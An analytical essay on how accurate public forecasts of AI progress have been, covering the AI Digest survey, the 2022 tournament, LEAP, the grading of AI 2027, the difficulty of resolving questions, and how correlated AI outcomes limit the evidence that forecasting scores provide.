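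Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year. Leakage did not cause these errors. Time-locking is essential for testing a language model that may have memorized the past, but people's public forecasts of AI progress mostly do not have this problem. A dated public forecast is already time-locked, without a secure server, a sealed program or an estimate of anyone's training cutoff.

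## How accurate have public forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Most public forecasters have expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The errors were often small in a survey that asked about benchmark scores one year ahead, but very large for mathematics. The outcomes can also be hard to establish.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a public survey from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025, on where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization. The 421 respondents were self-selected, coming mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and had unusually high expectations of AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw a greater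 than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

Five of the 11 questions were about the best score any AI system would achieve on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning engineering problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld has everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Two more questions were about AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology.

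| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
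| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, and those for OSWorld and Cybench were 13 and 20 points too low. Predicting no change would have been less accurate than the median forecast on all five benchmarks, but more accurate on public concern.

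The largest error was on revenue, partly because AI Digest's survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion if applied to $6.4 billion. The outdated figure can therefore explain about two-fifths of the $14.4 billion error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

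Some respondents also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 77% of these 906 intervals contained the outcome, which suggests that the respondents judged their uncertainty fairly well. But the intervals covered only seven outcomes, and AI outcomes tend to move together, so they provide much less evidence than 906 independent intervals would.

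The remaining four questions asked whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (the ability to act without human control), 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and 40% for persuasion. Epoch AI lists the persuasion question as unresolvable and the other three increases as having happened.

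Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. A good score for 2025 was therefore weak evidence about who was right about the longer term.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute gathered longer-range forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity in a four-stage process designed to reward both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations, as Hadshar describes. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

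Four of the resolved questions were about AI benchmarks or contests. Three covered the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened.

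| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Scored as a yes-or-no question about 2025, the Olympiad question gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

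Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The climate questions may help explain this, because the experts' optimism made their forecasts less accurate there. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts did so by more. Someone who expects technology in general to advance quickly would have done well on the AI questions and badly on these.

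Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't beat trend extrapolation. As in the AI Digest survey, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk.

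### LEAP

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most numerical questions, forecasters give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, so the organizers can later score their uncertainty as well as their central guess.

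The institute does not seem to have published accuracy scores for LEAP yet, since many of the questions concern the end of 2026 or later. But several of its forecasts already look far too low. The median expert predicted that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was 94% in October 2026. Todd, a LEAP panelist, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

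In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterward, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

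A forecast from spring 2026 did a little better. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate. It calls this length the model's "time horizon" and expresses it in hours of a human expert's work. Between April 20 and May 11, LEAP asked how long the best horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The public's median forecast was therefore too low before the survey closed.

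Early comparisons like these are biased toward showing underestimates. The best score on a fixed test can only rise, so a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong months or years before its deadline, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. For example, Todd predicted that leading AI companies would have annualized revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which he concedes may be too high. Superforecasters had predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two companies passed that by July.

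This bias cannot explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, where AI passed the forecast for 2030 more than three years early. Todd says his own forecasts were too low because he assumed that AI progress, which sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to the earlier trend. He also says he underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. On a steady trend, going from 10% to 20% may take only as long as going from 2% to 4%.

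### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's best-known question concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving one of the problems. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Todd, who thought he was more optimistic about AI than most, gave 7% by December 2027. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median estimate for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

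On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. The proof shows that a solution to the equations can develop a singularity, a point where it breaks down, in a finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covers the announcement and the dispute that followed. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. By early December, AI-assisted work had produced solutions to several of the prize problems, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

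On a plain reading, the event that experts gave a 10% chance by 2027 happened more than a year before the deadline. That ruling could be disputed on several grounds, and it determines whether the 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81 (yes) or 0.01 (no).

One doubt concerns the mathematics, because OpenAI's proof applies a smooth outside force to the fluid. Scientific American explains that Clay's version of the equations includes this force, but most experts leave it out because they assumed it made no difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats the force as the main reason to doubt that the result meets Clay's terms. The doubt matters less for LEAP's question now that AI has helped solve other prize problems.

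Experts also seem to have disagreed about whether the question required winning the prize. Clay's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. Many of the experts with low forecasts argued that this made a yes by 2027 almost impossible, however good AI became. Others were evidently forecasting when AI would help find a proof. That reading seems more natural, because the headline question is about solving a problem rather than winning the prize. But if some experts meant the award and others the proof, the median of 10% combines answers to two different questions. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

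The panelists also disagreed about what "substantially assist" meant. Some counted any meaningful speedup of human work, while one pointed out that the criteria required a contribution that people probably could not have produced without AI. OpenAI's result seems to meet even the stricter standard, because the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute subject expertise. The dispute over credit concerns whether OpenAI drew on unpublished work by two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. It does not change this assessment, because they had themselves used Anthropic's language models.

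### AI 2027, graded by its authors

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might progress up to and beyond human level, with dates and numbers along the way. They wrote that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), but their median estimates were somewhat later. A story like this has no probabilities, so neither the Brier score nor the log score can be applied to it.

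The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how quickly events moved relative to the AI 2027 scenario. On this scale, 1 means progress matches the scenario and 0.5 means it is half as fast. The paper puts the overall pace for the numerical predictions at about 0.65 and judges most of the others to be on schedule.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. In the story, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story.

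The overall figure also depends on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The authors preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, and got 0.58 to 0.66. That reason is sensible, but they chose the method after seeing the results, and someone who wanted to call the story nearly on schedule could have chosen the median of all 15 instead.

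On one item, the grade depends on which version of the forecast is scored. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. A contest would normally score the published curve, since that is what readers saw.

In early 2026, AI's contribution to AI research was among the items judged to be behind schedule. By November, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress by an amount the story had predicted for five months later. They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A grade based on such an uncertain estimate is much less reliable than one based on a company's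 revenue.

### How the choice of forecasts changes the verdict

*AI 2027* and the AI Digest survey at least included many predictions fixed in advance. Someone who picks well-known predictions afterward can reach almost any verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, collects what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. In September 2026 it counted only one of five settled predictions as correct. The failures included three overestimates of AI: that it would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

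The ledger's one success was the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, to which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The ledger and the tournament therefore show opposite errors. Bold predictions are more likely to end up in the ledger, and those that company leaders make about AI tend to set very early dates. Todd also found that these leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. In his view, what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

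Accuracy has also varied with the subject of the prediction. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions, such as chatbots developing into agents, mostly held up, but its predictions about politics and culture mostly did not. The 2025 survey showed a similar but weaker pattern, with more accurate forecasts for benchmarks than for revenue or public concern.

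### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey for 2026, which closed on January 25. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the survey's subjects as benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The questions resolve at the end of December, so the survey has no final results yet.

A few forecasters' public predictions give an early indication. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, placed third in the 2025 survey. She then predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate would rise from just under five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026, as her median forecast. About a month later she published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) similarly reports that by April,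 progress in coding had been faster than expected, and that Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of 2026, and she expected to be right about four of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof seems to refute this prediction, but Cotra had added that, in unclear cases, the AI's budget should be comparable to what a person would be paid for the same task. Daily Baltic reports that the computing and electricity for OpenAI's run cost an estimated $10 million or more. Whether that is comparable to a mathematician's pay depends on how many years one thinks the proof would have taken. According to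 Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October, so her prediction may fail even without this proof.

### Why an AI question is harder to settle than a death

In the mortality challenge, the definition of death stayed the same throughout the contest, and the hospital didn't choose which deaths to report. AI forecasts lack both safeguards. There are also only a few questions to score, so one doubtful ruling on whether a forecast came true can change the overall result.

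In April 2025, for example, a few months after the AI Digest survey closed, OpenAI replaced the framework that defined the risk levels the survey asked about. The new framework no longer tracked persuasion, so the persuasion question had no answer. It also replaced the CBRN category with one for biological and chemical capabilities, so AI Digest's interim report, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, announced that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous. Epoch AI's final table nevertheless gives the answer as yes, apparently because a later model, GPT-5.2, seemed to meet the old standard. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions avoided this problem only because OpenAI had reported the higher levels before it changed the framework.

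The forecasts look useless or fairly good depending on whether the CBRN question is counted, a decision made after the outcomes were known. Treating the median probabilities as one forecaster's answers gives Brier scores of 0.16 for cybersecurity, 0.12 for autonomy and 0.49 for CBRN. The average of the three is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Without the CBRN question, the average is 0.14, which is clearly better.

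#### Incomplete and revised results

The RE-Bench question asked about the original seven tasks, but the result that settled it covered only five. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 on those five. Its average over all seven would have been 0.81 if it had made no progress on the other two, or 1.24 if it had scored 1.5 on both. The median forecast was 1.1, which is close to the five-task result, but nobody knows how close it was to the answer to the original question. Other strong models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

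The Cybench result also came from an incomplete test, which used 39 of the original 40 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39, and the missing task could have changed its score by only about 2 points.

The OSWorld result was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis. The correction doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. Ranking respondents by the first figure would have favored those with lower forecasts.

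#### Tests that change

OSWorld also changed during the year, when a major update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks. About a tenth of the tasks use live information from the web. The starting score of 24.5% and the final score of 72.6% therefore come from substantially different tests. Respondents were in effect predicting both how much AI would improve and how the developers would revise the test.

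LiveCodeBench Pro replaces its problems regularly, which helps keep the answers out of models' training data. But a commenter on the institute's report pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems when LEAP asked its question, and that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. With so few problems, the standard error of a 33% score is about 12 points. LEAP's question uses the best score on any set, so an easy set or a lucky run can raise the result permanently. Picking the best of many entries in a contest inflates the winning score in the same way.

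The 2026 survey faces a similar problem, because a change in METR's measurements can change the answer to one of its questions even if the models are the same. The question is how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. Manifold's prediction market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, will use an updated set of tasks if METR releases one that is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. METR released a new version on January 29, 2026, four days after the survey closed. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the horizon grew faster on the new version than on the old one.

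#### What companies choose to report

A benchmark question is usually about the best published score, and AI companies publish many of those scores themselves, so the answer depends partly on which tests they choose to run and report. Many respondents to the 2025 survey expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these could suggest that their models were dangerous. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the median forecast was so low. These respondents may have been right about AI's hacking ability but wrong about whether companies would report it.

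The risk-level questions depended even more on disclosure, because they covered what OpenAI would report about its own models. If OpenAI had built a more dangerous model and not reported the result, the correct answer would still have been no.

Companies can also test their models under different conditions from outsiders. On FrontierMath, the 24% that respondents saw for OpenAI's o3 model came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final result of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7%. Part of the apparent agreement between forecast and outcome may therefore come from the change of tester. If o3's two scores differed because of how each group ran the test, OpenAI might have measured a score above 40.7% at the end of the year.

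Sources can also disagree about whether a reported score counts. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 71.7% of the SWE-bench Verified problems. AI Digest rejected this score because, by its account, the model had five tries at each problem and the survey allowed only one. Epoch AI's table still lists 71.7% as the starting score for people who answered after the announcement.

#### Respondents with different information

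OpenAI announced o3 while the AI Digest survey was still open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. People who answered in January therefore knew far more than those who had answered in early December, as if some teams in a DREAM contest had received extra training data.

The median FrontierMath forecast was roughly 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterward. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right mainly because these errors canceled out. If more people had answered early, the combined median would have been too low. Its accuracy is therefore poor evidence that either group understood how quickly AI was improving at mathematics.

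Rankings have the same problem, because a single ranking of early and late respondents partly measures when people filled in the survey. Of the 413 people in the survey's final ranking, 138 had answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Kokotajlo was 41st overall but eighth among the early group. Still, Cotra came third overall after registering her forecasts a week before the announcement, so answering early didn't rule out a high rank.

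Respondents also worked from imperfect starting figures. AI Digest told them the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. AI Digest also updated some other figures several weeks after the survey opened.

#### Who decides, and what the question means

In the 2025 survey, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided how the questions resolved and how to score them, and he also submitted forecasts. He had promised to stay anonymous in the ranking, though his colleagues were named. His anonymity removed the public reward for doing well but not the conflict of interest. There is no evidence that he favored anyone, but the arrangement resembles the self-assessment trap. The conflict matters more here than in a contest to predict deaths because so many of the rulings required judgment.

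Some questions ask forecasters to predict future opinions, so scoring them doesn't require a ruling on what happened in the world. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match for the world. The average expert's prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

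Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panelist is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030, while another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average vote share of 23%, but their views about AI are very different. The first expects most panelists to reject the rapid scenario, so she gives it almost no chance of winning the most votes. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the objection and changed its report to describe the figure as a predicted share of the panel.

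Critics also complained about the choice of scenarios. Murphy and colleagues summarize the slow scenario as a plateau near today's capabilities, but one critic argued that its full description already included very advanced AI. None of the three scenarios was slower, so a panelist who expected less progress would still have had to choose this one. In 2030 the institute will be able to count the votes exactly, but the count will measure what the panelists think of AI by then, which may differ from what AI can do.

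## How much independent evidence does a year of AI outcomes hold?

Thirty AI forecasts that resolve in the same year may provide only as much evidence as two to five independent ones. AI outcomes tend to move together, so a forecaster who is right or wrong about the general pace of progress will be right or wrong about many of them at once. Adding more questions provides much less evidence than it would if the outcomes were independent. It could take decades of yearly results to show that one good AI forecaster is better than another, although a few years might be enough to identify a very bad one.

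### The effective number of questions

Suppose forecasters A and B answer the same *n* questions. On each question, subtract B's Brier score from A's and call the result *D*. The average of these differences shows who did better, but it would have come out differently if the year had gone differently. Let *s* be the spread (standard deviation) of *D* on a single question, and assume it is the same for every question. Let *r* be the average correlation between the values of *D* on two questions. The variance of the average is then

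(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The 1 in the brackets comes from each question's own variation. The (*n* − 1)*r* comes from what each question shares with the other *n* − 1. With *m* independent questions, the variance would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of questions:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 30 questions with a correlation of 0.2, this is 30/6.8, or 4.4. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 30/15.5, or 1.9.

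| Questions asked | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

The effective number of independent questions never exceeds 1/*r*, however many questions a contest adds. At a correlation (*r*) of 0.2, going from 30 questions to 100 adds the equivalent of less than half an independent question.

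A toy example from Paleka and colleagues shows where the limit comes from. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, each visible coin in a series has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, each has a one-third chance. Before the secret toss, every visible coin has a 50% chance of heads. The correlation between any two visible coins is only 1/9, but this makes even a million of them worth no more than nine independent ones. After a few hundred tosses an observer can be almost certain how the secret coin fell, and further tosses only confirm it. A forecaster who had assumed heads from the start may simply have been lucky. Paleka and colleagues give the 2024 US presidential election as a real case, since it affected many political and economic questions about 2025.

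### Which correlation counts

The *r* in the formula is the correlation between score differences, which can be much lower than the correlation between the scores themselves. If both forecasters give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both get a Brier score of 0.81, so the difference is zero. A hard year that worsens both scores equally therefore leaves the difference between them unchanged.

A disagreement about the pace of progress does not cancel out when two forecasters' scores are compared. Suppose A expects fast progress and gives each of 30 milestones an 80% chance, while B gives each a 40% chance. A's score is better by 0.32 on each milestone that is reached (0.04 against 0.36), and B's is better by 0.48 on each one that is missed (0.16 against 0.64). If a new training method makes every system stronger and most of the milestones are reached as a result, A wins most of these comparisons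 for the same reason.

For yes-or-no questions the link is exact. If A states probability *a*, B states *b*, and the outcome *y* is 1 or 0, then

*D* = (*a* − *y*)² − (*b* − *y*)² = *a*² − *b*² − 2*y*(*a* − *b*).

Only the last term depends on what happens, so if A's probability is higher than B's on two questions, the correlation between the score differences is the same as the correlation between the outcomes. If A's probability is higher on one question and lower on the other, the correlation has the same size but the opposite sign.

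The amount of evidence depends on what the two forecasters disagree about. Suppose the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, and A's forecasts are higher than B's on 15 of the 30 questions and lower by the same amount on the other 15, perhaps because A expected more progress in mathematics and B expected more in robotics. The effect of the general pace of AI progress then cancels, and the 30 questions are as informative as 60 independent ones. If A's forecasts are instead higher by that amount on all 30, the questions are only as informative as 1.9 independent ones.

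Public disagreements about AI look more like the second case. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of respondents with later dates (*p* = 0.39), but even a significant difference would have shown only which group forecast 2025 more accurately. Surveying ten times as many people would make each group's average more precise, but everyone would still be forecasting the same five results.

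### How far one dimension explains benchmark scores

Researchers have measured how strongly benchmark scores correlate. A common method finds the single dimension, in effect one overall ability score per model, that accounts for the most variation in all the scores. Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 for 591 language models on 12 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which tracks how this dimension changed from 2019 to 2025, reports that it accounted for about 66% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's study.

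Later studies mostly found a larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 copy of the same firm's leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks in that copy was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The lowest share comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which had to estimate many missing scores.

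| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation along one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | not stated | not stated | about half |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

One dimension can also predict scores. According to Zhu, work on "observational scaling laws" by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) placed models in a space with a few dimensions and used it to predict their performance, including on tasks where a model acts as an agent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and used one number per model. Their method is behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall measure of AI progress. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a slope *α*. The predicted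 score is

*σ*(*α*(*C* − *d*)),

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 25 it explained 71%.

Under this model, one surprise in the pace of progress can decide many forecasting questions. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Suppose the best model now scores 50% and 12% on two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 2. After a year, the scores would be 71% and 25% if capability grew by 0.45 units, or 79% and 34% if it grew by 0.67. If the faster pace occurred, a forecaster who had expected the slower one would be too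 low on both benchmarks, and on every other benchmark that still had room to rise.

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the dominant dimension. Models may have one underlying ability that makes them better at everything, or they may have many separate abilities that companies improve at the same time because customers want them all and the companies can afford the work. As long as the funding continues, the distinction matters little for counting evidence, because either explanation would make results rise together. If companies had to choose which abilities to improve, results would stay this closely correlated only under the first explanation.

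### From model scores to forecasting errors

These correlations overstate the correlation between forecasting errors. They arise partly because old models do badly on everything and new ones do well. Forecasters already expect that, and only departures from what they expected can produce correlated errors.

Krakauer removed the average upward trend from each benchmark. The main dimension's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average remaining correlation was 0.71. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that fall ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the release date may explain a lot of the shared variation or none of it. Zhu also describes a thesis by Kearns, who adjusted for model size instead, which lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

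A yes-or-no question discards some information, which lowers the correlation further. If two scores follow bell curves and have a correlation *ρ*, and each question asks whether a score will exceed its median, the correlation between the answers is (2/π) × arcsin *ρ*. Krakauer's 0.71 becomes 0.50, and Kearns's 0.48 becomes 0.32. By the effective-number formula, any number of such questions would be worth at most 2.0 independent ones with Krakauer's correlation, or 3.1 with Kearns's.

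This is a rough substitute for the right measurement, because the studies compare models with one another, while a forecaster's error depends on how a year's best models compare with what people expected. Measuring the correlation between those errors would take many years of forecasts on comparable questions, and nobody seems to have done it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of progress: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks. The first three sped up at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On those three measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Forecasts that extended the earlier trends would have been too low on all three because of the same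 development.

### Autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science within three months. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof appeared on September 8. On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers (Scott Aaronson, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis, which like Navier–Stokes is a Millennium Prize Problem, was proved with AI the same month.

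Two more results followed in December. An Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) covers OpenAI's December 4 disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

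Suppose that in August one forecaster had given a 20% chance that AI would solve each of these six problems by the end of the year, and another had given each a 5% chance. Each solution would then be four times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. If the six outcomes were independent, together they would favor the first forecaster by 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1. The record would look the same if one cause had decided all six, but it would then favor that forecaster by only 4 to 1.

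The truth must lie somewhere between, but there are signs of a strong common cause. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its internal models found the core of the company's refutation on October 16, ten days before OpenAI released its version. It is more likely that both companies' models had recently become good enough to solve this old problem than that both companies got lucky in the same month. Another shared cause is the companies' willingness to spend millions of dollars on a single proof, which a forecaster could misjudge while being right about the models.

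Some questions are also logically linked. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis implies the ordinary one, so it had to be false once the ordinary one was. A contest with questions on both would have counted one discovery twice.

The calculation overstates the optimistic forecaster's advantage because it includes only problems that were solved. A list written in August would also have included problems that are still open, such as P versus NP, the central question about which problems computers can solve quickly. If the list had mixed the six solved problems with many unsolved ones, the forecaster who gave 20% would have lost some of that advantage.

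### What did not move with the rest

AI outcomes are not completely correlated. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median forecast was far too low for revenue but too high for public concern about technology. The benchmark forecasts did not all miss in the same direction either, since the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Of the seven numerical outcomes, five were above the median forecast and two below. Seven fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time, so these results are consistent with independence, but seven outcomes from one year are too few to rule out a moderate common factor.

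In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, all four AI results showed faster progress than either group expected. This may be partly because the forecasts covered three years instead of one. An error about the general pace of progress builds up over time, but within a single year, chance events such as a revised test can matter as much as the pace.

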